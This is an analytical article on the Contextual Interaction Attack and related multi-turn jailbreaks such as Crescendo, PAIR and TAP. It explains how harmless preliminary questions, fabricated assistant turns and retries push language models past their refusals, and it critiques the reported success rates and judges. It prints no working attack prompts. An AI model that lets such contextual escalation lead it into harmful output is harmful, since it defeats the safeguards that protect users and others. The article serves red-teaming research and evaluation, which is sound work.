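# The Contextual Interaction Attack: how earlier turns of a conversation can lead a language model past its refusals

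## Jailbreaking before February 2024

The Contextual Interaction Attack is a method for getting a large language model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Yixin Cheng, Markos Georgopoulos, Volkan Cevher and Grigorios Chrysos published it in February 2024. An attacker asks a few harmless-looking questions, lets the model answer each one, and only then asks for the harmful content. A jailbreak is any input or conversation that gets a model past its refusals. Many jailbreaks existed by early 2024, and nearly all the automated ones used a single message.

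### How a chat model writes

A language model continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the probability of a whole reply as a product of these steps. For a text x and a reply of three tokens, that gives:

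p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Every factor after the first depends on tokens the model has just produced, so the opening of a reply strongly affects the rest. Zou and colleagues found that a few words of agreement at the start were often enough to get a model to complete an answer it would otherwise have refused to give.

A chatbot is a language model with some software around it. The software joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and some labels for the speakers into one text, called the context, and the model continues that text from the point where the assistant's turn begins. When the user sends a second message, it is added to the end of the context and the model processes the whole conversation again. The model's own first reply is now part of its input, and is processed in the same way as the rest.

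A user can therefore shape the context without writing all of it, because the user's questions influence the model's replies, and those replies influence later ones. Some APIs accept an entire conversation at once, so the caller can also make up the assistant's turns, and the model will continue from them even though it didn't write them.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and judges

Models learn from huge amounts of internet text, some of it objectionable, so developers train them a second time to decline certain requests. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this. People talked to a chatbot, saw two candidate replies at each turn and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used those choices to train a preference model that gives harmful replies a low score, then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot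 favor replies that score well. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts the same next-token probabilities as the first round of training, so a refusal is a strong tendency that other text in the context can counteract.

A jailbreak succeeds when the model's reply provides what the harmful request asked for. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person asking how to cut down a stop sign. Relevant instructions count as a jailbreak, but a refusal or an explanation of how stop signs are made does not. A judge, which can be a person, another model or a simple rule, decides whether each reply counts. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge counts a success.

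Automatic judges of whether a jailbreak succeeded make different mistakes. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) tested six on 100 prompts and replies that three experts had labeled. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time. A rule that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak agreed 80% of the time, but wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless replies. Llama Guard, an open classifier, wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless replies but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard for their main experiments because they preferred to undercount jailbreaks.

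The choice of judge can matter a good deal when attacks rarely succeed. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and found that 23 gave no definition of harm. They then ran eight judges on identical replies. For one attack, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, and two judges disagreed about which of two Llama models was weaker, while a human annotator saw little difference. But all eight put a far stronger attack, which disables refusal inside the model, at least 58 points ahead. A wide gap between two attacks will therefore probably remain under a different judge, but a gap of a few points may not.

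### Four attacks that fit in one message

Cheng and colleagues later compared their method with four earlier attacks. The oldest is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), by Zou and colleagues, which appends a string of tokens to the harmful request. A search procedure gradually changes these tokens until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search requires the model's weights, but some of the suffixes it found also worked on closed models.

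PAIR, by Chao and colleagues, is a black-box attack that needs only the target model's text replies. A second model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the second model uses the score to improve the prompt. TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, turns this single line of revisions into a tree. The second model writes several variants at each step, an evaluator discards those that no longer match the request, and the highest-scoring of the rest go on to the next round.

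The In-Context Attack (ICA) requires no search. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed several harmful questions, each with a compliant answer, before the request they wanted answered. Models tend to continue the pattern of such examples, and the method succeeded on 81% of requests to GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues also offer a theory of why a few examples suffice. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful part, with a small weight λ, and a safe part with weight 1 − λ. Safety training makes λ small but never quite zero. Each harmful example answer is at least e^Δ times likelier to come from the harmful part than from the safe one, where Δ measures how distinct the two are, so each example multiplies the odds on the harmful part by at least that factor. To come within ε of the harmful part's full level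 of risk, it is enough to have k examples, where

k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

The logarithm is worrying because training that makes λ ten times smaller adds only (ln 10)/Δ to the number of examples needed. However, the proof makes the strong assumptions that a model splits cleanly into two parts and that earlier conversation affects neither of them. It also depends on the examples being harmful, and gives no reason to expect that harmless questions and answers would shift the odds.

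All four attacks send the harmful request in a single message, along with the text meant to prevent a refusal. In PAIR, two models exchange text, but only the attacking model sees the history. Chao and colleagues write that the target responds to each new prompt "without context or history", and they left multi-turn conversations to future work. ICA contains something like a dialogue, but the attacker prepares all of it beforehand.

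These papers largely used the same test questions. Zou and colleagues had released AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Many were near-duplicates, so Chao and colleagues selected a subset of 50, which Mehrotra and colleagues describe as covering 32 categories. The table gives the success rates that Mehrotra and colleagues report on those 50, with GPT-4 as judge; the GCG figures come from Chao and colleagues. Vicuna and Llama-2 have public weights, while GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus are closed.

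| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 54% | needs weights | needs weights |
| PAIR | 94% | 0% | 60% | 24% |
| TAP | 98% | 4% | 90% | 60% |

Each of the 50 requests accounts for two percentage points, so TAP's lead over PAIR on Llama-2 amounts to two requests. Rates also vary widely between experiments. GCG's 54% success rate against Llama-2 compares with 2% in another experiment by Chao and colleagues, on a different set of 100 requests, and 4.2% by human count in Wan and colleagues' test on the full AdvBench. The three experiments differed in their requests, judges and settings. A success rate from this literature is therefore informative mainly in comparison with other rates from the same experiment.

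### Attacks through conversation

By February 2024, people had been attacking chatbots over several turns for years. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), crowdworkers held 5,784 conversations with bots and tried to trick them into offensive replies, marking each reply safe or unsafe as they went.

Ganguli and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. They recruited 324 crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation, and suggested about four turns per conversation. The workers made 38,961 attacks, most of them one to four turns long, on models of up to 52 billion parameters. They read each of the model's answers before deciding what to try next, and at the end rated their own success from 0 to 4. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. But the workers had no set list of requests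 and no set procedure, and roughly 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks. So the study doesn't establish what the extra turns contributed.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues replaced the human attacker with a second language model. It talked to a chatbot built on the language model Gopher for up to 16 turns, eight on each side. The attacking model saw the whole conversation before writing each new line and was instructed to provoke the chatbot subtly, without being too toxic itself. Perez and colleagues generated 4,000 dialogues per method and ran a classifier over the chatbot's replies. With every adversarial method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. The attacker only had to elicit an offensive remark, however, not an answer to a particular forbidden question.

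The main attacks in two 2023 papers are not real conversations, although the papers' names suggest they are. In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses it had memorized. Their "multi-step" prompt contains three utterances: a known jailbreak text, a reply in which the assistant accepts it, and a request for the address. Li and colleagues wrote all three, including the assistant's reply.

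The paper's simpler comparison condition used a real exchange. The researchers sent the jailbreak text, collected ChatGPT's actual reply, and submitted both along with the question. They tested 88 addresses of employees at the energy company Enron, which had probably appeared many times in the training data. Asking directly recovered none, the version with the real reply recovered 26, and the version with the invented reply recovered 37. The invented reply may not explain the difference, because that version also had an extra sentence encouraging ChatGPT to guess. Neither version recovered any of 100 rarer addresses. In both, the first message was an open jailbreak attempt rather than a harmless question.

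Bhardwaj and Poria (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*, wrote a dialogue between two invented characters, one asking harmful questions and one willing to answer them. They put the script into one prompt, with the harmful question as the latest line, and asked the model to fill in the response. They report that this worked on more than 65% of harmful questions with GPT-4 and 73% with ChatGPT. The model wrote only the last line of the script and took part in no actual conversation. *CHASE*, a 2026 conference paper by Hao, Li and colleagues, groups the chain of utterances with multi-turn methods that adjust the prompt after every reply, but the original attack does not do this.

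Another part of the same paper contains a more interesting precedent. Bhardwaj and Poria had ChatGPT write 9,536 conversations for safety training, averaging about seven turns each. In each, a questioner with a hidden harmful aim asks harmless questions to build trust and collects the information in pieces. This approach, published in August 2023, is very close to the idea of a preliminary question. But ChatGPT wrote both sides, the assistant's answers were mostly safe, and the purpose was to make a model called Starling harder to attack. Bhardwaj and Poria did not test the questions on a separate target model.

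### The claim to be first

In the October 2024 abstract of their paper, Cheng and colleagues call their method "a first multi-turn approach that leverages benign preliminary questions". If this means it was the first multi-turn attack of any kind, the claim is wrong by about four years. Crowdworkers were attacking chatbots over many turns in 2020, and Perez and colleagues had automated the process by 2022. Cheng and colleagues had some excuse for overlooking this, since few automated studies used multiple turns. *Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming* still described the vast majority as single-turn in September 2024, although it listed the work of Perez and colleagues among the exceptions. Crescendo and other multi-turn attacks had also appeared between February and October 2024.

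The rest of the phrase makes the claim easier to defend. None of the earlier works described here has an automated procedure that starts from one specific forbidden request, writes harmless questions leading up to it, puts them to the target model one at a time, and then makes the request with the model's own answers in the context. Bhardwaj and Poria had such questions without a target. Perez and colleagues had a target but did not start from a specific request. However, some of the crowdworkers who improvised nearly 39,000 attacks very likely began with innocent questions and worked up to a harmful request, so the tactic is probably older than the paper, even if the automated version was new.

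## The attack and its results, February to October 2024

Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues first described the Contextual Interaction Attack on February 14, 2024, in *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks*. They also presented it at a 2024 workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR, in a talk titled *Leveraging Context in Jailbreaking Attacks*, and posted a revised paper on October 2.

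The October revision added two target models (Claude 2 and Llama-3), a comparison with ICA, tests against five defenses, the claim to be first and an appeal to Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar. In February, Cheng and colleagues had used no system prompts and a temperature of 0.3, which leaves some randomness in the choice of tokens. In October they used default system prompts and set the open models to always pick the most likely token. The attack's success rate fell from 56% to 52% on Llama-2-7b, and rose from 78% to 86% on GPT-3.5 and from 80% to 86% on GPT-4. The two GPT-4 scores are for different models, however, because the October score comes from a version that OpenAI released in April.

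In both versions, Cheng and colleagues write that they will share their preliminary findings with OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, and that they "coordinated with them" before publication. They don't report what the developers replied, and they don't list Anthropic even in the revision, where they attack Anthropic's Claude 2. In February the team withheld the attack prompts from the public and offered them to researchers on request. In the October version, they write both that they have released the prompts openly and that they will share them on request if a venue accepts the paper.

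### The formalism

Cheng and colleagues write the target model as a function g. It takes a message ε and a context c, and returns a reply g(ε | c). A second function, f, gives the probability that a reply is harmful. A typical jailbreak applies some transformation h to the request, such as adding a suffix or translating it into another language, and the attacker wants the h that maximizes

f(g(h(ε) | c))

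In the earlier attacks that Cheng and colleagues have in mind, c is empty and h does all the work. Their own attack fills c with a conversation. If ε₁, ε₂ and so on are the attacker's messages and α₁, α₂ and so on are the model's replies, then

cᵢ = {ε₁, α₁, …, εᵢ₋₁, αᵢ₋₁}

αᵢ = g(εᵢ | cᵢ)

So c₁ is empty, c₂ contains the first question and its answer, and c₃ contains two of each. After n preliminary questions, the attacker sends the attack query ε and receives g(ε | cₙ₊₁). If n = 0, this is the same as asking directly. Cheng and colleagues don't rewrite the objective for this case, but it follows from the definitions that the attacker chooses ε₁ to εₙ to maximize f(g(ε | cₙ₊₁)).

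The distinction between h and c is partly a matter of convention, because the model receives one continuous text either way. ICA puts a whole invented dialogue before the request, for example, and Cheng and colleagues count that dialogue as part of h and treat c as empty. The function f is also less strict than the measure used in the experiments. A reply can be harmful without answering the request, but the human judges looked for replies that effectively addressed it.

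### How a request becomes a conversation

An auxiliary model, WizardLM-70B, writes the questions in one go, without searching for the best ones. Its prompt contains three handmade examples, which are the same for every request, and then the new request. Each example shows a forbidden request and a series of messages leading up to it. The model continues the pattern without extra training.

By default, the conversation has three turns: two preliminary questions and then the attack query. The first question is innocuous and concerns the general subject, and the second moves closer to what the attacker wants. The target model answers each question before the next message is sent. If it refuses a preliminary question, the attack fails, because the auxiliary model doesn't receive the target's replies and can't adjust.

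In the paper's examples, the auxiliary model also writes the third message, which often depends on the earlier turns for part of its meaning. Context could therefore help the attacker both by making the target more willing to answer and by allowing the last message to leave out the words most likely to cause a refusal. Many of the examples also present the subject as an article or a novel, a device that single-turn jailbreaks also use.

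Cheng and colleagues argue that the attack works because the model treats the conversation so far as safe, so the last question does not trigger a refusal. They add that, in preliminary experiments, models treated their own text as safer than harmful text from a user, but they give no figures.

The revision also includes a rationale from linguistics. In Chomsky's transformational grammar, sentences with different surface structures can share one deep structure, as an active sentence and its passive counterpart do. Cheng and colleagues equate the deep structure with the core meaning of the forbidden request, and the surface structures with the preliminary questions. The analogy doesn't really fit, because a preliminary question that meant the same as the request would be just as harmful, and the method depends on the preliminary questions being harmless.

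*JADE* (Zhang, Pan and Yang, 2023) had already applied Chomsky's theory more literally. Its software parses a harmful question into a tree, then replaces words, moves phrases and adds structure while keeping the core meaning, until models stop refusing. This raised the average rate of unsafe replies from about 20% to over 70%. The Contextual Interaction Attack uses no such grammatical rules. Neither the February version nor Cheng and colleagues' workshop abstract mentions Chomsky, and the method does not depend on the theory.

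### Results on 50 requests

The main experiment used the 50 AdvBench requests that Chao and colleagues had selected, with people as judges. These are the October figures:

| Attack | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 | Llama-2-7b | Vicuna | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 86% | 86% | 12% | 52% | 90% | 96% |
| TAP | 74% | 80% | 8% | 4% | 98% | 92% |
| PAIR | 62% | 60% | 6% | 10% | 94% | 90% |
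| GCG | needs weights | needs weights | needs weights | 50% | 98% | 96% |
| ICA | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 12% |

On Llama-2, the Contextual Interaction Attack succeeded on 26 requests, one more than GCG. It had a much larger lead over the other black-box attacks, PAIR and TAP, which succeeded on five and two requests. Every attack did badly on Claude 2, where the new attack beat TAP by two requests. Cheng and colleagues attribute the low scores to Claude's ability to detect harmful content.

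The Contextual Interaction Attack's six-request lead over TAP on GPT-4 may not be real. The February and October versions of the paper give identical scores for PAIR and TAP on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the settings and the GPT-4 model changed in between. Cheng and colleagues probably reused the earlier scores rather than rerunning the attacks. With GPT-4 as judge, Mehrotra and colleagues report 90% for TAP on a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 84% on the later GPT-4 Turbo. The Contextual Interaction Attack scores 80% under a GPT-4 judge. Mehrotra and colleagues also cut replies off at 150 tokens, while Cheng and colleagues allowed 1,024, which gives the target more room to fulfil the request.

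The new attack does, however, need far fewer queries. It sends the target three messages and makes one or two calls to the auxiliary model. Against GPT-4, Mehrotra and colleagues counted an average of 28.8 queries to the target for TAP and 39.6 for PAIR, and they put GCG at about 256,000 on the open models. TAP and PAIR can also keep trying until something works. The new attack uses one short, prewritten conversation, so doing about as well as TAP is a good result even if its lead disappears.

 

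The ICA row deserves little weight because it shows 0% on GPT-4, where Wei and colleagues reported 81%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that filters on closed models catch the harmful words in ICA's examples, but the gap is so large that the two teams probably also ran very different tests.

Vicuna is the only model on which the new attack succeeds less often than GCG, PAIR and TAP. Cheng and colleagues mainly blame the auxiliary model, which refused to write questions for some requests. They counted each refusal as a failure. But refusals can explain at most two of the five failures on Vicuna, because the team used the same questions against every target and 48 of the 50 requests succeeded on Mixtral.

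Cheng and colleagues also compared the attack with handwritten jailbreaks on two other sets, of 32 and 50 requests. The attack beat the best handwritten jailbreak on all four models tested. It did less well on neutral questions and requests for misinformation, where the replies tended to drift from the original request.

### Three judges and a newer model

The revision includes automatic scores alongside the human ones. They come from a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases and from GPT-4, which rates each reply from 1 to 10.

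| Judge | Mixtral 8×7B | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-8b | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 96% | 60% | 64% | 92% | 88% | 90% | 12% |
| Human | 96% | 52% | 60% | 90% | 86% | 86% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 50% | 58% | 90% | 76% | 80% | 10% |

The attack clearly works on most of these models whichever judge scores the replies. But GPT-4's scores are lower than the human judges' on every model except Vicuna, by as much as ten points. Cheng and colleagues give these alternative scores only for their own attack, so the ranking of the attacks could change under another judge. They also don't mention hiding which method produced each reply, as Mehrotra and colleagues did when they labeled replies by hand.

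Human evaluators could count a harmless answer as a success, as one published example shows. Llama-2 refused a direct request for detailed information on a nuclear weapons program. The earlier turns of the conversation led it to answer, but it only listed well-known organizations that publish estimates of warhead numbers.

By human count, the attack succeeded more often on Llama-3-8b (60%) than on the older Llama-2-7b (52%). Cheng and colleagues think the newer model is better at understanding the context that the preliminary questions build. That is possible, but they did not test the explanation, and the difference amounts to four requests.

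### Do the questions transfer?

An attack transfers if prompts made for one model also work on another. Cheng and colleagues compare their attack's 86% on GPT-4 with 14% for TAP and 6% for PAIR, both measured with prompts that those attacks had found on Vicuna. The percentages measure different things. Mehrotra and colleagues took the 49 TAP prompts that had succeeded on Vicuna and replayed them on GPT-4, where seven worked. Chao and colleagues also replay only prompts that succeeded on the first model. The figure for the Contextual Interaction Attack is the same as its main result, a share of all 50 requests. Its questions were never fitted to a particular target, and each target writes new answers to them.

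A fairer figure would be the share of requests successful on Vicuna that also succeeded on GPT-4. The published totals put limits on this share. The attack succeeded on 45 requests with Vicuna and 43 with GPT-4, so at least 38 of the 50 must have succeeded on both. The share is therefore at least 84% (38 of 45) and at most 96% (43 of 45). The same calculation for Llama-2 gives 47% to 58%, while none of TAP's 49 prompts worked on that model. The comparison is badly constructed, but it is still true that these questions carry over to other models far better than TAP's prompts do.

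The transfer table also seems to contain a mistake. For TAP prompts found on GPT-4, it lists 0% on Vicuna and 50% on Llama-2, but Mehrotra and colleagues report 29 of 45 on Vicuna and none of 45 on Llama-2. The February version listed 56% instead of 50%. The 56% matches their result for GPT-3.5 (25 of 45), so the numbers are probably in the wrong columns.

### What the preliminary questions contribute

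Cheng and colleagues removed or changed parts of the attack one at a time to find out which ones matter. They ran each test twice on Llama-2-13b with 15 requests, chosen because simpler attacks failed on them, for a total of 30 trials per condition. The last column converts the reported percentages into numbers of trials.

| What the target received | Reported success rate | Successes in 30 trials |
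|---|---|---|
| Two random questions, then the plain request | 6.7% | 2 |
| Two random questions, then a reworded request | 13.3% | 4 |
| A reworded request only | 20% | 6 |
| One preliminary question, then the attack query | 73.3% | 22 |
| Two preliminary questions, then the attack query | 87.6% | 26 (86.7%) |
| Three preliminary questions, then the attack query | 90% | 27 |
| Four preliminary questions, then the attack query | 83.3% | 25 |
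| Two preliminary questions in one message, then the attack query | 73.3% | 22 |
| Two preliminary questions and the attack query in one message | 40% | 12 |
| Mixtral's questions and answers pasted in with the attack query | 93.3% | 28 |

Both versions of the paper give the default attack a score of 87.6%, which is not possible with 30 trials. Twenty-six successes would be 86.7% and 27 would be 90%, so the reported number is probably 86.7% with its last two digits swapped.

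The 30 trials also provide less information than 30 independent trials would, because Cheng and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness between runs of the same request. Even if all 30 were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 26 successes would run from about 70% to 95%. The results for two and three preliminary questions differ by only one trial. Cheng and colleagues suggest that four questions do worse because the replies overfill the model's context window. Four replies of 1,024 tokens would fill Llama-2's window of 4,096, but the drop from three questions to four is only two trials and may be chance.

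Adding the first preliminary question raised the count from 6 to 22, a difference far too large to be chance. The questions also have to be relevant, since random ones worked no better than none. This is the best evidence in the paper that related context, and not just a longer conversation or a politely reworded request, gets the model to answer. The rates themselves don't carry over to other requests. The default attack had a much higher success rate here than the 52% it had on the smaller Llama-2-7b, probably in part because the 15 requests were specially selected.

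The last two rows of the table compare the questions with and without answers. When one message contained both questions and the attack query, the attack succeeded 12 times. When the message also contained answers written by Mixtral, it succeeded 28 times. The answers therefore seem to matter a great deal, but Llama-2-13b did not have to write them or receive them over several turns. This counts against the suggestion that models become less cautious because they wrote the context themselves.

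Cheng and colleagues explain Mixtral's success as a source more simply, by its weaker safeguards. Llama-2 sometimes refuses a preliminary question, which ends the attack. Mixtral's answers may also have been more forthcoming, which could hide a small advantage for a model's own words. Testing for that advantage would require giving the target the same text, once as its own earlier replies and once as part of the user's message.

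### Limitations the team acknowledges

Cheng and colleagues list three limitations. They consider human judges necessary, which makes it hard to test thousands of requests. The attack is faster than PAIR or GCG, but its several rounds of conversation take longer than pasting in a handwritten jailbreak. They have no theory that guarantees success or sets upper or lower bounds on the success rate, a gap they say most jailbreaking methods share. They also warn that their results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, collected within a seven-day window for each model, may not be repeatable because companies keep updating closed models.

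## Later multi-turn attacks and the dispute over why they work, 2024 to 2026

The Contextual Interaction Attack follows a script written in advance, and a single refusal ends the attempt. Most later multi-turn attacks adjust to the target's replies, and many have high reported success rates, but researchers disagree about how much the conversation contributes. Some of the success might come from extra attempts, from wording that would work just as well in one message, or from lenient judging of the replies.

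### From fixed questions to adaptive ones

Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) published a closely related attack the same month in *Speak Out of Turn*. They split each AdvBench request into a few milder questions, then used the last turn to combine or reverse the model's answers. Their method spreads the harmful content over several replies, while Cheng and colleagues use the early replies mainly to prepare for one harmful answer.

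Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced the Crescendo attack that April in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker starts with a general question and bases each new message on the target's last reply. If the target refuses, the attacker deletes the refused question, rewords it and tries again. Manual attacks, with up to four attempts per task, succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of task and chat system. They succeeded on all ten tasks against Claude 2, where the Contextual Interaction Attack had a 12% success rate. The two results aren't directly comparable, because some of the Crescendo tasks were mild, such as writing a profane rant about inflation, and a person chose the questions.

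Crescendomation, the automated version of Crescendo, allows a fairer comparison. Russinovich and colleagues ran it on the AdvBench subset against four other attacks, including the Contextual Interaction Attack. They report that it did 29% to 61% better than the other four on GPT-4, and 49% to 71% better on Gemini Pro, a Google model that Cheng and colleagues had not tested. The Contextual Interaction Attack, with its fixed script, did clearly worse than the adaptive attack, although Crescendomation could also recover from refusals that would have ended the older attack.

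Later methods changed other parts of the procedure. ActorAttack (2024) approaches the harmful subject through characters connected with it and can switch characters when one line of questions fails. Foot-in-the-Door (2025) makes each request slightly more sensitive than the last and adds intermediate requests where a step is too large. X-Teaming (2025) divides planning, questioning, checking and rewriting among several models.

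By August 2026 there were enough of these attacks to need sorting. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 45 multi-turn methods and defined four types, which can overlap:

- Dialogue escalation uses earlier turns to change how the model interprets a later request.
- Strategy refinement plans or revises the route to the goal.
- Trajectory branching explores several related conversations.
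- Session splitting divides the task among separate conversations and combines the results outside them.

Li and colleagues classify the Contextual Interaction Attack under dialogue escalation alone, in a subgroup for manipulating context. They classify Crescendo under both dialogue escalation and strategy refinement. Of the 45 methods they list, 40 use dialogue escalation, but only 11 use it alone.

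Li and colleagues seem to misclassify the attack in two ways. They say it uses an adaptive attacking model, but the auxiliary model never receives the target's replies. They also group it with attacks that exploit a model's tendency to give the latest text more weight. Cheng and colleagues had instead guessed, without testing it, that the earlier context matters more than the last message in deciding whether the model answers.

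An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how much an attack gains by adapting to the conversation. They built three versions of X-Teaming with the same limit of seven turns and the same number of retries. One followed a single fixed plan, one chose among plans according to their scores, and one used a language model to reason about the conversation so far. On 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o, these succeeded 54%, 64% and 82% of the time. On Gemini 3.1 Flash, the figures were 27%, 34% and 47%. The versions differed in several ways at once, so adapting alone doesn't explain the gain. Still, the fixed plan succeeded on more than half the requests to GPT-4o, which makes the original attack's results on that model easier to believe.

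### Extra attempts and lenient judges

A ten-turn attack gives the target model ten chances to make a mistake. If a harmful request has even a small chance of getting through each time, repeating it will eventually work, so the attack may succeed without any help from the earlier conversation.

Li and colleagues tested this on 100 requests under three conditions. They asked directly, repeated the request up to ten times with minor rewording after each refusal, or used Foot-in-the-Door, which also had ten turns. GPT-4o judged the replies.

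| Approach | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Repeated request | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Repetition added between two and six points, while gradual escalation added at least 39. Both conditions had the same turn limit, so this supports the view that the content of the earlier turns matters. But the repeated requests were nearly plain, and they came in one conversation after a growing series of refusals, so the model may have continued the pattern. A harder test, which this experiment did not include, would give a strong single-message attack, such as PAIR, as many fresh starts as a multi-turn attack gets turns.

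More attempts do raise the success rates of multi-turn attacks. In May 2026, Zhang, Wei and colleagues reran five of these attacks on 159 harmful requests for *MT-JailBench*: Crescendo, ActorAttack (under its later name, ActorBreaker), Foot-in-the-Door, X-Teaming and Chain of Attack, which tracks how close the replies come in meaning to the harmful request. They first ran each attack with its original settings and judge, and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then tested two restrictions separately. The first limited every attack to ten exchanges, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. The second counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The table gives the results on GPT-4o, and its last column gives those on GPT-5 with both restrictions.

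| Attack | Original settings | Ten exchanges | Three judges agree | Both restrictions | Both, on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 11.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% | 25.2% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% | 18.3% |
| ActorAttack | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% | 10.7% |

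The ranking changes completely, with Crescendo moving from fourth place to first and Foot-in-the-Door falling from third to last. ActorAttack succeeds less than half as often with fewer exchanges, while Foot-in-the-Door's results depend mostly on its judge.

That last result also makes the 71% in Li and colleagues' test less convincing. They used a different judge from any of these and applied it to all three conditions, but an attack that escalates gradually may produce many answers to a milder version of the request, and a lenient judge would count more of those as jailbreaks than it would plain refusals. Still, requiring three judges to agree is strict, because one overcautious judge can rule out a real jailbreak.

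Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of using repeated runs. Crescendo's question writer used the same general strategy each time, with a high level of randomness, while X-Teaming's question writer got a new planned strategy for each run. The two reached similar success rates, but Crescendo got there sooner. Repeating the same strategy may therefore be about as useful as planning a new one. However, each run was a whole conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that repeating single messages would work as well.

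Extra attempts and lenient judging therefore explain a good part of the highest scores, but probably not all of the success, since Crescendo still worked on about two-thirds of the requests to GPT-4o with both restrictions in place. The Contextual Interaction Attack was not among the five attacks tested. It uses three messages and no retries, so the limit of ten exchanges would not lower its score, but a stricter judge could, as the GPT-4 judge did in Cheng and colleagues' own tests. Li and colleagues did not rerun it either, so neither team's results indicate how it would do on newer models.

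### Do the turns matter?

Zhou and colleagues put their milder questions into a single message to see whether the separate turns were necessary. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated about 10% of GPT-4's replies harmful, compared with 38% to 39% of the conversations with separate turns. The rates also fell for GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and two Claude models. This suggests that separate turns help the attack, though part of the difference may arise because the judge rated whole conversations, which contain more text that could count as harmful. Llama Guard, used as judge instead, flagged fewer than 9% of GPT-4's multi-turn conversations in this test.

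The strongest evidence against the need for multiple turns came a year later. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model. They discarded the model's replies and put the user's messages into one prompt, formatted as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a short program. They compared these single prompts with the original conversations on four models, counting a reply as harmful if GPT-4o scored it at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

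| Format | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 71.5% | 88.5% | 67.0% | 80.1% |
| Bulleted list | 81.4% | 83.2% | 63.1% | 88.8% |
| Numbered list | 68.2% | 87.3% | 62.6% | 87.5% |
| Program | 85.8% | 88.6% | 59.2% | 86.8% |
| Best of the three formats | 89.0% | 95.5% | 70.6% | 95.9% |

The claim that one message beats the conversation by up to 17.5 points comes from the last row, which gives the single-message attack three attempts and the conversation only one. The individual single-message formats did better than the conversation in six of twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. In ten of the twelve, they produced fewer replies with the maximum harmfulness score than the conversation did. One message was often about as good at getting some harmful content, but usually not as good at getting a full answer.

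Even so, this is a serious problem for any claim that an attack needs several turns. Cheng and colleagues had reported that putting all the questions in one message failed in preliminary tests, and concluded that the model's responses were also necessary. In their ablation, a single message also worked far better with answers in it than without.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Ha and colleagues told the model to answer every question in order, so its earlier answers were already in its context when it reached the last question. Their method removes the pauses between turns but can still produce the intermediate answers, so their results count more against the importance of turns than against the importance of context. Allowing the model to answer only the last question would better separate the effects of turns and context.

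The original conversations were also at a disadvantage because people had chosen the later messages in response to one model's replies, and the fixed messages couldn't be adjusted for a different model. The comparison might have come out differently with a live attacker.

### Does the order matter?

If context works by preparing the model for the final request, the order of the earlier questions should matter. Li and colleagues tested this with the MRCJ attack, which draws those questions from a collection labeled by how malicious they are. Before each of 50 AdvBench requests, they tried three arrangements: increasingly malicious questions, only mild questions, and questions from different levels in random order.

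| Arrangement | Vicuna-7b | Vicuna-13b | Mistral | ChatGLM | Qwen2 | Llama-3 | Gemma-2-9B |
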